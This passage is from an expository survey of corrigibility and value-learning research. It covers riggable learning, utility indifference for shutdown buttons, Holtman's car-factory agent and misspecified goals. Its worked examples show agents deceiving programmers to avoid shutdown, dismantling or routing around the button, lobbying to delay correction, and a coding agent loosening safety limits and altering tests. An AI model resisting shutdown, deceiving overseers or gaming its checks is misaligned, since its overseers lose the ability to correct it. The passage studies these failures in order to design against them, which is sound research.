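Their example is a child who is choosing between banking and medicine and will adopt whichever career the first parent they ask recommends. The banker's reward function is easier to satisfy and gives a reward of 10, while the doctor's gives 1. If the child is sure that the parents agree, asking either one reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child picks a reward function by picking a parent, so the process is riggable.

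Suppose each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other. The chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because the parents may disagree. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child would make banking certainly right by asking her and medicine certainly right by asking him, and no fact about that family could make both true.

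This can do damage. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is normally rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it is rewarded if its side loses. Whether or not it does, it has an even chance of getting the reward function that favours white, so the process is unriggable. The agent reverses the rule because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong's condition on every fact would forbid this, because the reversal changes which side the agent favours for any given result of the toss.

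A riggable process can lead an agent to sacrifice reward under every reward function it might learn. Suppose asking the mother reduces the reward by one point under both reward functions. A child who knows what each parent will say still asks her, because that yields 10 − 1 = 9 points instead of 1, although asking the father is better by either function. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice. Any riggable process would lead to one under some relabelling of its reward functions.

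They also trained agents on a version of the family problem in a small grid. Money lies just north of the agent and a stethoscope just south. The father stands one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. An agent that asks neither parent keeps an even mixture of the two reward functions. For comparison, they treated the mother's answer as correct. In the table, u is the function she would name, and M is the standard agent's function over histories. The counterfactual agent always tries to maximise u.

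| Expected answers | Standard agent | V(M, M) | V(u, M) | Counterfactual agent's score by u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first row, the standard agent knows what the mother will say but walks over to hear it anyway, because its reward function changes only when it hears her answer. In the second, it avoids a question whose answer it knows. In the third, it asks the father only because he is nearer. These worlds are too small to show how a large system would behave, but they distinguish the score an agent expects from the score its designers would give it.

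Being uninfluenceable doesn't guarantee a sensible goal. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same optimal behaviour, if we allow enough possible environments. In their construction for the parents who answer independently, the right reward function is 1½ times the banker's minus half the doctor's if both would answer "banker", and an even mixture of the two if they would disagree. A child who hears "banker" from one parent can't tell which case applies, and the two functions average to the banker's. The child is now learning about a fact, but that fact isn't a sensible basis for choosing a career.

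### Giving the agent something fixed to learn

Armstrong and colleagues use the example of a reward function written in an envelope to illustrate one way to make learning uninfluenceable. An agent that must maximise whatever somebody wrote there an hour ago can't affect its goal, but one that must maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour can write its own. The designers can instead define the goal as what the envelope would have contained in an hour if they had never switched the agent on. The agent can still put a note in the envelope, but it learns nothing from that note about what the envelope would have contained without it.

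The same method works for any learning process. Designers choose a default policy and define the right reward function as the one the process would have produced had the agent followed that policy. Everitt and colleagues call this a counterfactual reward function in their analysis of reward tampering. The method requires a safe default policy, one that barely influences what the user asks for. The agent must also be able to learn what causes the user's updates, and those causes must be the same in the actual and hypothetical worlds. With this knowledge, the agent in the rocks-and-diamonds grid would predict the user's correction and gather diamonds.

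*Value learners & wireheading* similarly suggests a model of value updates that leaves out how the agent's actions could affect those updates. The post proposes testing any design by asking whether the agent would gain by pressing a button that could rewrite human brains. An agent with this kind of model wouldn't, even if the model were inaccurate.

A counterfactual agent may ignore a real correction. Suppose a user sees a robot break a vase and adds a penalty for breakages. If the default policy is to stand still, then under that policy the vase would not have broken and the user would not have added the penalty, so the robot ignores the penalty.

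Everitt and colleagues describe an alternative, direct learning, in which the agent tries to maximise the intended reward function itself. The agent never observes this function, so it treats what the user does or says as evidence about it. Designers have to supply a prior, which gives the initial probability of each possible reward function, and a likelihood, which gives the probability of the user's behaviour under each one. The agent can't learn the likelihood from experience because it never sees the intended rewards. Designers could assume that the user acts more or less rationally in pursuing the task, but that assumption can fail for data the agent has tampered with. If the likelihood is wrong, the agent may also dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

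A direct learner's only possible reason to influence the user's data is to make it more informative, under assumptions like those for the change-considering planner, such as that the data affects the world only through the agent. This influence is usually welcome, though Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent might forcefully interrogate the user. They suggest combining either design with a change-ignoring planner that doesn't anticipate changes to the learning process. If learning caused problems, the user could then replace the process with one that always returns the current reward function. The question of which utility should judge arises again when the learning process can change, and they answer that the agent should optimise what its current process is expected to produce.

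Armstrong and colleagues think that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want uninfluenceable learning must therefore settle much in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

### Refining values by reflection

An agent can also learn about its values without a teacher, by considering its options in more detail. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) gives the example of an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange. At first, each sees only a choice between dividing it and fighting over it. After some thought, the arborist realises that the seeds matter most and the baker that the rind does, so they can divide the orange in a way that suits them both.

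In their model, the agent splits an option A into two more specific versions, worth u₁ and u₂. If q is the probability that A would take the first form, the present value of A must satisfy

U(A) = E[q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂]

This reflection principle resembles conservation of expected ethics, because the agent can't expect A to look better or worse on average after more thought. Suppose A is the agent's best option, worth 6, and is equally likely to result in either of two versions. The agent expects to find that one version is worth 8 and the other 4, but it doesn't yet know which is which. After reflecting, it can choose the better version, so reflection is worth 2. London and Mohseni prove that the expected gain is positive whenever the agent thinks the two versions might differ in value. If each round of reflection also loses some utility and the gains shrink, the agent should stop when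 the next expected gain is smaller than that loss.

London and Mohseni use the refined values to evaluate the result, as Armstrong does in his solution to Cake or Death. They confine their claim to refinements that specify commitments the agent already endorses, so it gives Gandhi no reason to take the pill. But their principle constrains only an average, as does the unconditional version of Armstrong's condition. Given two ways to reflect, an agent would prefer one it expected to produce values of 11 and 1 over one it expected to produce 8 and 4. This preference makes sense if the larger difference already existed and reflection would reveal it, but not if the method of reflection would create it.

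Reflection may also help an agent that can't decide how to weigh its values. Someone torn between honesty and compassion might think of a way to tell the truth that is better on both counts than any alternative, so the weights would no longer matter. London and Mohseni prove only that an agent that reflects has some chance of finding such an option, provided its beliefs don't rule one out.

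## Compensating an agent for a change of goal

A realistic agent resists a change of goal because it expects to lose utility. Its designers could try to compensate for the loss, as Armstrong did for agents that learn their values. When the goal changes, the designers' formula adds a constant, called the compensation term, to the agent's utility so that its expected utility stays the same. The agent then gains nothing by causing or preventing the change, a property known as indifference. Designers can use this method without understanding the goal they are replacing, though it doesn't determine which goals are right.

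### The price of a shutdown

The simplest change of goal is an order to stop. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) models it in three steps. The agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. If they press the button, a utility function that rewards shutting down applies; otherwise the agent's normal one does. Soares and colleagues want an agent that shuts down when told to, neither prevents nor causes the press, builds successors only if they obey the button too, and otherwise pursues its normal goal.

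Suppose normal work is worth 10, shutting down when ordered to is worth c, and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the shutdown button. The agent can deceive them, which lowers the value of its work to 9 but cuts the chance to 10%. Honesty is worth 5 + 0.5c and deception is worth 8.1 + 0.1c, so the agent deceives them if c is below 7.75. If a deception also lowers the value of its work to 9 but raises the chance to 90%, the agent uses it if c is above 10.25. Soares and colleagues prove that such actions always have thresholds like these. They think setting c too high could be very dangerous, because an agent that can't reach the button might do harm on purpose to get somebody to press it.

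As the agent loses less utility by deceiving people, both thresholds move towards 10, which the agent could get if nobody pressed the button. In this small model, the designers can set c to 10. They could also add penalties for deception, but Soares and colleagues argue that the agent would then look for ways to mislead people that the penalties don't cover. They compare adding penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread, which nobody would do to repair it.

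Designers of a more capable agent wouldn't know what its work would be worth. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) had already proposed a way for the agent to work out the balance itself. The paper imagines a person with a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. Normally, the AI would take control of the explosives before defecting. If it valued being blown up as highly as succeeding, it would skip that step, because a simpler plan is more likely to work, and the person would still control the detonator.

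The proposal depends on a random event. Suppose the button sends a signal along a wire, and somewhere on the wire a random process either lets the signal through or blocks it. Take all the possible worlds that share one history up to that point. Let U₁ be the average utility of those in which the signal gets through, and U₀ the average of those in which it doesn't. The agent's new utility function leaves the blocked worlds alone and changes the others to

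u − U₁ + U₀

The worlds where the signal gets through now also have an average utility of U₀. If shutdown was worth 0 on average and continuing was worth 10, every world with a shutdown gains 10. The agent still prefers some of these worlds to others, but it has no preference about whether the signal arrives. The designers can then make the signal extremely unlikely to be blocked, so the shutdown almost always works.

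Armstrong recommends using a quantum measurement as the random event, because its probability stays constant. If the agent could work out in advance that a block was impossible, it would have to average over impossible worlds, which means dividing by zero.

The agent must also be unable to link the event to anything else. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes a proposal without this protection. The agent always gives a weight of 75% to its normal goal in worlds where nobody presses the button and 25% to its shutdown goal in worlds where somebody does. Suppose an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting Earth. The agent could commit to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid hits. The asteroid would then miss in every world where the button isn't pressed, and those worlds would keep their 75% weight, so the agent would act as though the button could deflect asteroids. In Armstrong's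 version, the worlds that the agent compares have the same history up to the random event, so the agent gains nothing from such a plan.

People had also suggested making the AI believe that nobody would ever press the button. Armstrong objects that this belief is hard to define and that giving a powerful system false beliefs could have unpredictable effects. His agent has accurate beliefs but acts as if the signal would always fail. One reader doubted that this was much safer, since the agent would still make all the plans that the false belief would lead to. Armstrong and O'Rourke later proved that if an event is unriggable, an agent whose reward is constant whenever the event happens behaves just like an agent that considers the event impossible. The reader was therefore right about the agent's behaviour, but its beliefs remain correct and its designers can still use them.

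### From one goal to another

*Proper value learning through indifference*, a forum post by Armstrong, extends the idea to replacing one working goal with another. It begins with a donor who gives £10 a day to a malaria charity and values a donation to Oxfam at a tenth as much. If somebody else gives £9 to the malaria charity, the donor can send the £10 to Oxfam and be no worse off. Similarly, Gandhi's price for becoming a murderer is the difference, by his present values, between what he would do as he is and what he would do afterwards. This is V(u, u) − V(u, w), and designers can pay it by adding it to the agent's utility:

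w + V(u, u) − V(u, w)

This first formula doesn't work, because the agent will measure its utility by w after the change, and the zero point of w is arbitrary. Suppose w is u − 10. The agent will behave exactly as before, so V(u, w) equals V(u, u) and the compensation is zero. But its utility falls by 10, so it would resist the change. If w were u + 10, it would give up as much as 10 units of utility to bring the change about.

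The corrected formula subtracts what the agent expects to achieve by the new function. When the agent changes from u to w, its utility becomes

w − E(w | u→w) + E(u | u→u) + earlier constants

u→w means that the signal to change gets through, and u→u means that a random process permanently blocks it. An agent that becomes a w-maximiser expects V(w, w) under its new utility function, and one that remains a u-maximiser expects V(u, u) under its old one. The formula therefore subtracts V(w, w) and adds V(u, u).

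In the three-option example, where u = (10, 6, 0) and w = (0, 8, 12), a change to w gives the agent the utility function w − 12 + 10. The agent will then pick C, which is worth 12 under w, so the change is worth 10 in expectation, the same as no change. Without the −12 and +10 terms, a realistic u-agent would compare V(u, u) = 10 with V(u, w) = 0 and give up almost 10 units to stop the change. Under the first formula, the change would be worth 12 + 10 − 0 = 22, and the agent would give up almost 12 units to ensure that it happened.

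V(u, w) doesn't appear in the corrected formula, so the agent receives the full V(u, u) however much damage its successor does by the standard of u. With this utility function, Gandhi could take the pill without expecting any loss, even though people would still die.

The random process gives E(u | u→u) a clear meaning. The agent has to estimate what would have happened if its goal had stayed the same, and such hypotheticals are often hard to define. But if the signal has one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of failing, the agent can calculate an ordinary average over the possible worlds in which it fails. The block has to be permanent, or the average would include worlds in which the agent changed its goal a little later.

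The constants accumulate if the goal changes several times. Suppose the agent that now maximises w − 2 later changes to v = (6, 10, 0). Subtracting V(v, v) = 10 and adding V(w, w) = 12 makes its utility v − 10 + 12 − 2 = v. It will pick B, which is worth 10, the same value the original agent expected at the start. The method requires bounded utilities, because otherwise the expectations might be infinite.

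### Acting as if the goal will stay the same

In Theorem 4.1 of his 2015 paper, Armstrong uses three lemmas to show that the agent acts purely as a u-maximiser until the change and purely as a w-maximiser afterwards, and that it gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change.

Lemma 4.2 covers an agent that can influence which goal it will receive, at no gain or loss to u. In the example, becoming a v-maximiser and becoming a w-maximiser are both worth 10, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. The values that an agent like the one in Cake or Death might acquire from an answer would therefore give it no reason to avoid asking the question.

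In Lemma 4.3, the agent can do something now that helps or hurts its later goal but doesn't affect u. If it raised the best score available under w from 12 to 20, the formula would subtract 20 instead of 12, and the change would still be worth 10. So the agent doesn't prepare for its new goal, even if it knows exactly what that goal will be.

Lemma 4.4 gives the agent a choice between gaining a units of u now and gaining b units later, when it will have a different goal. It acts now if a is larger and waits if b is larger. If a is 5 and b is 6, it waits, its goal changes, and it never collects either. This happens because E(u | u→u) is an average over worlds in which the agent keeps its goal and does collect the 6. Armstrong sums up the agent's behaviour in one rule, which is to choose the action a that maximises

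E(u | a, u→u)

This agent is a change-ignoring planner, and it wastes effort like the planner that starts moving a boulder just before its goals change. Unlike that planner, the compensated agent has a utility function that makes this plan the best one, so it would follow the plan even if it were perfectly rational and had accurate beliefs.

A reader of the post pointed out that the agent doesn't satisfy conservation of expected ethics, because it keeps maximising u today even if it knows that it will maximise w tomorrow. Armstrong agreed, and said he had settled for a weaker condition, in which the agent doesn't care about changes to its values. In the 2015 paper, he says the big remaining problem is making the agent converge on desirable values. If its designers choose a bad rule for updating goals, the agent will follow it.

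Another reader worried that the agent would let a saboteur or an accident change its goal just as readily. Armstrong replied that only approved changes trigger the compensation, such as those that follow certain conversations with certain people. The agent would resist any other change as an ordinary maximiser would. The designers therefore have to define precisely which changes are approved, and an agent can exploit mistakes in that definition.

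### What the agent no longer protects

Lemma 4.3 also allows the agent to damage its own future. Suppose it can gain 0.01 units of u by burning the materials needed for option C. Its successor would then have to choose B, which is worth 8 according to w, instead of C, which is worth 12. The formula would subtract 8 instead of 12, so the agent would lose nothing and gain 0.01. It would sacrifice any amount of later value for a small gain now. Armstrong acknowledges that this may be undesirable, but says that indifference requires it.

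The button and the code that responds to it are also at risk, because the agent has no use for either under u. Armstrong notes that the agent might dismantle the button's mechanism if it needed the raw materials. He credits Soares and colleagues with pointing out that the agent might not preserve the machinery for updating its values and could build successors without it. They concluded that no proposal had yet met all their requirements and called the problem "wide-open".

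Arbital gives an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein, two of the authors of *Corrigibility*, that traces the problem to the compensation term itself. If N is the normal utility function and S the shutdown one, the agent's utility after a press is S + θ, where

θ = V(N, N) − V(S, S)

Suppose normal work is worth 10 and a proper shutdown is worth 5 under S, so θ is 5 and the total after a button press is 10. If the agent removes its shutdown code, pressing the button leads to a disaster worth −100 under S, but θ rises to 110 and the total is still 10. Because θ subtracts V(S, S), it offsets any value lost under S when the agent damages its ability to shut down.

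Calculating θ once and never changing it doesn't solve the problem either. The agent would then disagree with later versions of itself that calculated a different θ, and would have reason to interfere with them.

*Learning values versus indifference* contrasts this weakness with that of an agent that is uncertain about its values. Such an agent preserves its learning process but may also manipulate it, and indifference removes the reason to do either.

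### A way around the button

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that the timing of the calculation also matters. In the example, a human recommends actions to a machine, which can choose a safe action worth 1 or a risky one. The risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and only the human knows which. In 10% of cases, a programmer's sign error makes the machine value the risky action at either 2 or 54, so it takes the risk whatever the human recommends. It therefore loses 50 in 5% of all cases, which lowers the expected result by 2.5. Since no case can bring more than 2, the expected result is negative.

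A shutdown button helps if the machine must pass it before the risky action takes effect, and if its code forces it to obey. The human recommends the safe action and orders a shutdown if the machine takes the other path. A working machine earns the human 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an expected 0.9. But if there is a path around the button, the faulty machine takes it. A large reward for shutting down makes even the working machine shut down, so the human gets nothing.

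Carey then tries a simple form of indifference. When the machine reaches the button, it receives as much for shutting down as it would expect for carrying on from there. If the path around the button is slightly worse for the machine, it goes to the button and obeys, and the human again gets 0.9. But if the detour brings even a trivial benefit, such as another use for the button's parts, the machine takes it, and the expected result is negative. This happens because the compensation only makes the two outcomes at the button equal, and the machine chooses between the button and the detour before it gets there.

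The designers could instead set the reward for shutdown equal to what the machine would get by avoiding shutdown. Carey objects that this makes the machine exactly indifferent, which leaves its choice undefined. If the human decided every tie, the machine would have to defer whenever its actions could affect the chance of a shutdown, and there would be little point in making it autonomous. He leaves the problem unresolved.

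The agent in Theorem 4.1 has a related weakness. It is indifferent to the change of goal, but not to the side effects of preventing that change. If taking the button apart increased u slightly, the agent would do it.

### The robot that hands out wristbands

Armstrong and O'Rourke use the example of a robot at a concert to develop several indifference methods. Half of the guests are old enough to drink, and the robot judges a guest's age correctly two times in three. At the door, it can give a guest a wristband, refuse one or check the guest's ID. A human checks 1% of guests afterwards and corrects any mistakes. The robot loses 1 point for asking for ID and 1 for each mistake the human finds. Later, it works at the bar, where it earns 1 point for serving a guest with a wristband and loses 1 for serving a guest without one.

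If the robot cared only about its work at the door, it would give wristbands to the guests who look old enough. When it adds the points from both jobs, this policy earns about 0.5 per guest, while giving everybody a wristband earns 0.99. The robot therefore gives one to everybody.

One solution is to use the counterfactual method from value learning and make checking every ID the default policy, so that extra wristbands earn the robot nothing. The robot doesn't have to follow that policy itself, which would score −1. However, people can't use actual wristbands to control the robot, because its reward depends on hypothetical ones.

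A causal counterfactual instead counts drinks only for guests whose ID a human has checked. Serving those with a valid ID earns a point, and serving the others loses one. The robot usually can't tell which guests have been checked, so it does best by treating every guest according to its estimate of their age. A third method cancels all rewards unless a human checks the guest, so the robot behaves as if humans check everybody. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that under each of these methods, the robot gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes are old enough.

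They also use compensation to switch the robot from its goal at the door, u, to its goal at the bar, w. After the first job, the robot receives V(u, u) − V(w, w), where both values cover the rewards still to come. An extra wristband that would earn one more point at the bar also reduces the compensation by one point, so the robot at the door gains nothing by handing it out. The robot hands out wristbands according to apparent age and then serves everybody who has one.

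These methods stop the robot from manipulating its later rewards, but the switch from one goal to the other is still fragile. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting the compensation term. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new goal, which gives the agent a small reason to look after that goal. In the three-option example, subtracting 99% of V(w, w) would make the change worth 12 − 11.88 + 10 = 10.12. But the agent would then no longer be fully indifferent to the change. If it could influence whether the change happened, it would give up almost 0.12 units to bring it about.

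### A car factory that can lobby

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, designed an agent to meet the objection about the update mechanism and tested it in a simulated car factory. At each step, the agent can build ten petrol cars or ten electric ones. A petrol car earns 2 points and an electric car earns 1. After six steps, people stop wanting petrol cars and press a button, after which each new petrol car loses 2 points. The agent can also build nine petrol cars and use the remaining capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press.

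Each lobbying action sacrifices one car, worth 2 points, while each step of delay is worth 10 points, so without compensation the agent lobbies for delay. When one lobbying action could delay the press by 1.5 steps or more, nobody pressed the button during the 25-step simulation. Raising the reward for electric cars after the press to exactly 2 points stopped the lobbying. At 1.5 points the agent lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 points for an earlier one.

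Holtman's agent calculates the right balance when the press comes, using a two-argument value function in which the decision utility is the reward function stored in the agent's computer. At the press, the agent receives

V(N, N) − V(S, S)

where N is its reward function before the press and S the one after it. With this payment, the agent built petrol cars for six steps and electric cars after that, at every level of lobbying power shown. It never lobbied.

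These are the same two terms as in Armstrong's formula, but the reward function is now part of the simulated world, where the agent's actions can change it. Soares and colleagues placed the utility function outside the world, so their agent had no reason to protect it. Holtman considers this choice partly responsible for their negative result. His agent is realistic in the sense of Everitt and colleagues, and it resists changes to its combined reward function, including the part that applies after the press. In one test, it could alter the reward for electric cars before the press. It was indifferent to any new value below 2, which would not change its choices, but it refused a value of 2 or more.

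A good enough offer can overcome this protection. In Holtman's example, a magical cat offered the agent free petrol cars to delete its compensation term. The agent turned down four cars but accepted six, then lobbied to delay the button press. With a penalty of 10,000 points for any change to the reward function, the agent would need an offer of about 5,000 cars. But such a large penalty might lead the agent to devote a lot of resources to protecting its computer from meteorites, or to give cars to anyone who made even an unconvincing threat to alter its reward function.

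The agent also has the weakness that Carey identified. It pressed or disabled the button when doing so raised production by 1% for one step, and left the button alone when doing so lowered production by 1%. Holtman proposes making interference difficult. For example, the agent could keep its original goal only while it receives regular messages signed with a secret key. People would then press the button by stopping the messages, and the agent would have to break the encryption or steal the key to disable it.

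Compensation alone still leaves the agent careless about its later goal. In one run, it upgraded its petrol production just before the press and never used the upgrade. In another, a fault was going to stop all electric production at step ten. The agent could have prevented this at step three by giving up one car, but it didn't, and it produced nothing after the fault.

Holtman therefore adds a penalty of 10,000 points for any situation before the press in which V(S, S) is below 5, so that an agent with the later goal can always achieve at least that minimum. The table compares the two designs.

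| Situation | Compensation only | Compensation and minimum |
|---|---|---|
| A fault will end electric production | Doesn't prevent it | Gives up one car to prevent it |
| A second petrol line can be stoppable or unstoppable, at equal cost | Is indifferent | Builds the stoppable one |
| A new line will make only petrol engines | Has no reason to make it stoppable | Has no reason to make it stoppable |

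The engine line is an exception because S counts only finished cars, so it deducts no points for engines. Holtman expects that capable agents will usually want successors they can stop and redirect, since their own plans may change. He also suggests that society could make stoppable components cheaper to buy. These are reasons for optimism, but they are weaker than the proof he gives for the rest of the design.

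The minimum also limits how much later value the agent will sacrifice, but it does not prevent the trade. If V(S, S) were 100, the agent could still reduce it to 5 in exchange for one more petrol car, because the formula does not penalise a loss above the threshold.

Holtman proves that the agent behaves as intended if the world meets certain conditions. The agent must always have a best action that leaves its reward function intact, and the rest of the world must not react to which function is stored in its computer. He accepts that no design works in every world, since an unstoppable weasel might chew through the wiring. He also says his later work includes a case where an agent meets all the formal requirements but still accepts correction less readily than people would like.

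## Choosing the goals of another agent

An owner who hires a manager, or a designer who builds a machine, can choose the delegate's goal. An owner with utility function u wants to choose the delegate's utility function w to maximize V(u, w). Under the usual assumptions, setting w equal to u is optimal, because V(u, w) never exceeds V(u, u). But owners can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they need to know how much they could lose if w differs from u. When the assumptions fail, an owner can do better by deliberately giving the delegate a different goal.

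### A goal that is nearly right

Suppose w scores every outcome within e of its score under u. Averaging can't increase the error, so E[w | π] is within e of E[u | π] for every policy π. Let π_u and π_w be the best policies for u and w. Then

V(u, w) = E[u | π_w] ≥ E[w | π_w] − e ≥ E[w | π_u] − e ≥ E[u | π_u] − 2e = V(u, u) − 2e

Evaluating a policy with one utility function instead of the other lowers its value by at most e, and the proof makes this switch twice. Between the two switches, it uses the fact that no policy has a higher value than π_w under w. The owner's loss, V(u, u) − V(u, w), is therefore at most 2e.

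The owner can lose the full 2e. Suppose two options are worth 10 and 8 under u, and both are worth 9 under w. Then e is 1, and the delegate may pick the option worth 8, a loss of 2. An outcome here means a whole history, so small errors at each step add up. When an agent's own utility function is slightly wrong at every step, the bound gives the same limit that Tětek and colleagues proved. A difference in scale alone does no harm, so the owner can rescale w before measuring the error.

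This guarantee requires w to be accurate on every outcome, however strange. Suppose there are 10,000 possible outcomes and w matches u exactly on 9,999 of them, the best of which is worth 10. The remaining outcome is worth −1,000 by u but 11 by w. The average error is only about 0.1, and an inspector who checks 100 outcomes at random has a 99% chance of finding nothing wrong. But a delegate that can bring about any outcome will choose the bad one, leaving the owner 1,010 worse off than under the best outcome. Because the delegate looks for the highest score, it tends to find outcomes that w badly overrates, even when they are so rare that random checks would probably miss them.

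The proof shows that the loss is at most the amount by which w underrates π_u plus the amount by which it overrates π_w. If w had scored the bad outcome at −5,000 instead of 11, the error would have been larger, but the owner would have lost nothing. So designers are safer scoring unfamiliar outcomes too low than too high, provided they can specify which outcomes count as unfamiliar.

### Rewarding the means

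Designers often mistakenly reward progress towards a goal as if it were part of the goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, an AI assistant should look for healthier ice cream, but one that misreads her choice as a liking for vegetables will cook more of them.

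They show how much harm this can do in a world with three states. The agent earns 0 per step in the common state. When it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε and reaches the means, where it earns −1. There it can stay or move on to the goal, where it earns M. After the goal it returns to the common state. The designer wants the highest average reward per step.

Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always tries to move on spends about 100 steps in the common state for each visit to the goal. It earns 99 per visit over 102 steps, or 0.97 per step. Suppose w assigns 5 to the means instead of −1 and otherwise matches u. Staying at the means then earns 5 per step under w, while visiting the goal as often as possible earns 105 over 102 steps, or 1.03 per step. The w-agent therefore stays at the means forever. V(u, u) is 0.97 and V(u, w) is −1, the worst possible average.

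Any score above about 0.99 for the means would have the same effect. The error is only 2 points in a world where the goal earns 100. This doesn't contradict the 2e bound, because the bound applies to average rewards, and an error of 2 per step is more than twice the highest average reward any agent can earn.

Marklund and colleagues measure this type of mistake by the weight β in

w = (1 − β)u + βV*

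Here V*, the value of a state, includes the reward the best policy can expect to collect from there on, measured relative to its average. They prove that for any fixed β above zero, the w-agent ends up with −1 per step if M is large enough and ε small enough. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a β of just over 2% is enough.

They also explain how the mistake could arise when a program learns a reward function from people. In a common method, people choose between two short clips of behaviour, and the program finds the reward function whose totals over the clips best predict those choices. But a person may prefer a clip because it ends in a promising state. Suppose people add the value of the final state to the rewards in the clip. If each clip shows a single step, both clips start from the same state, and there are enough comparisons to link all the states, then with unlimited data the program learns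 V*, apart from a constant, which corresponds to a β of 1. With longer clips, it learns some mixture of reward and value.

Marklund and colleagues prove their theorems about harm only for the three-state world. They expect similar trouble wherever a goal is hard to revisit and an unrewarding step towards it is easy to repeat, but leave a general proof to later work. An earlier experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, in which agents learned Atari games from human feedback, provides some evidence. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent had to cross a ladder to fetch a key but stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive compulsive disorder. It might keep persuading patients to resist an urge for one minute and never build up to longer periods, because a cured patient would leave and stop producing rewards.

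Designers can reward progress more safely with a method that Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999, which adds rewards without changing the ranking of policies. It adds reward when the agent gets closer to the goal and subtracts the same amount, after allowing for discounting, when the agent moves away again. The agent therefore gains nothing overall by going back and forth or by waiting partway to the goal.

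### How much a designer would have to specify

More capable agents can bring about more outcomes, so a goal that was accurate enough for a weak agent may fail for a strong one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on passing simulated tests. A weak agent would struggle to get any change accepted, but a very capable one might notice that protective shutdowns cause most outages, loosen the safety limits that trigger those shutdowns, and alter the simulator so that its code still passes.

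The paper defines a catastrophe by comparing an uninformed agent with an expert agent that has an arbitrary goal. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that pursues an arbitrary goal may rearrange the world into something worthless. Let V₀ be the best expected score, by u, of a policy chosen with no information about u or the environment. Let b be slightly above the expected score of an expert agent whose goal contains no information about u. In the cases the paper discusses, b is close to zero and V₀ is much higher. A result is catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold t between b and V₀, so a catastrophic agent does worse than a machine that accomplishes nothing.

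Marklund and colleagues then prove a lower bound on how much information about u an agent's goal must contain to avoid catastrophe. In bits, it is

(1/p) × [t log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b))]

The factor in square brackets grows with the difficulty of identifying a single safe outcome. The quantity p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. If p is small, the designer has to identify many safe outcomes, because the agent probably won't be able to reach the first few.

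With t = 0.5, b = 0.01 and p equal to one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which any designer could supply. Reducing b to one in a trillion raises the bound to about 19 million bits, or 2.4 megabytes. The theorem alone therefore doesn't show that safe goals are out of reach, and the result depends on what we assume about b and p. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the agent might need millions or billions of alternatives. If so, the task is hopeless, but these figures are rough guesses.

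The theorem also assumes that learning the score of one outcome reveals nothing about the score of any other. Human preferences are more regular. Someone who learns that a fire in one house is bad can infer that a fire in the house next door is bad too. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes to share a score, and the paper argues that this wouldn't help much if similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. But the second theorem still assumes that nothing learned about one group applies to another.

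A final theorem shows that an agent with limited capabilities can get useful results from a poor goal. The theorem applies to an agent that balances scoring well under w against staying close to a set of uninformed policies. Unless those policies are all equally good, some choice of w and some degree of restraint give a better result than V₀, however little information the designers can provide about u. The proof doesn't specify how much restraint to use. In practice, designers try to do something similar by keeping a trained language model close to its original version or by stopping training early. Marklund and colleagues also recommend revising the goal while the agent is working, since their bound applies to goals that designers fix in advance.

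Another approach, from *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), is for the agent to treat w as evidence about u. The paper assumes that the designer chose a w that leads to roughly the right behaviour in the situations the designer had in mind. Many different functions u could have led to that choice, so the agent has reason to be cautious when it encounters an outcome to which those functions assign different values.

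### When a rival can see the goal

An owner may also deliberately give a delegate a goal that differs from the owner's own. Economists developed the theory of strategic delegation in the 1980s to explain why the owners of a company might not want their manager to maximise profit. The main papers are Vickers's *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm* (1985), Fershtman and Judd's *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987) and Sklivas's *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* (1987). In their models, owners first choose their managers' goals, and then the managers compete, each knowing the other's goal.

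Suppose two companies sell the same product, and the margin on each unit (price minus unit cost) is 12 minus their total output. A manager who maximises profit and expects the rival to produce q units will produce (12 − q)/2. If both managers do this, each produces 4 units. The margin is 12 − 8 = 4, and each owner earns 16.

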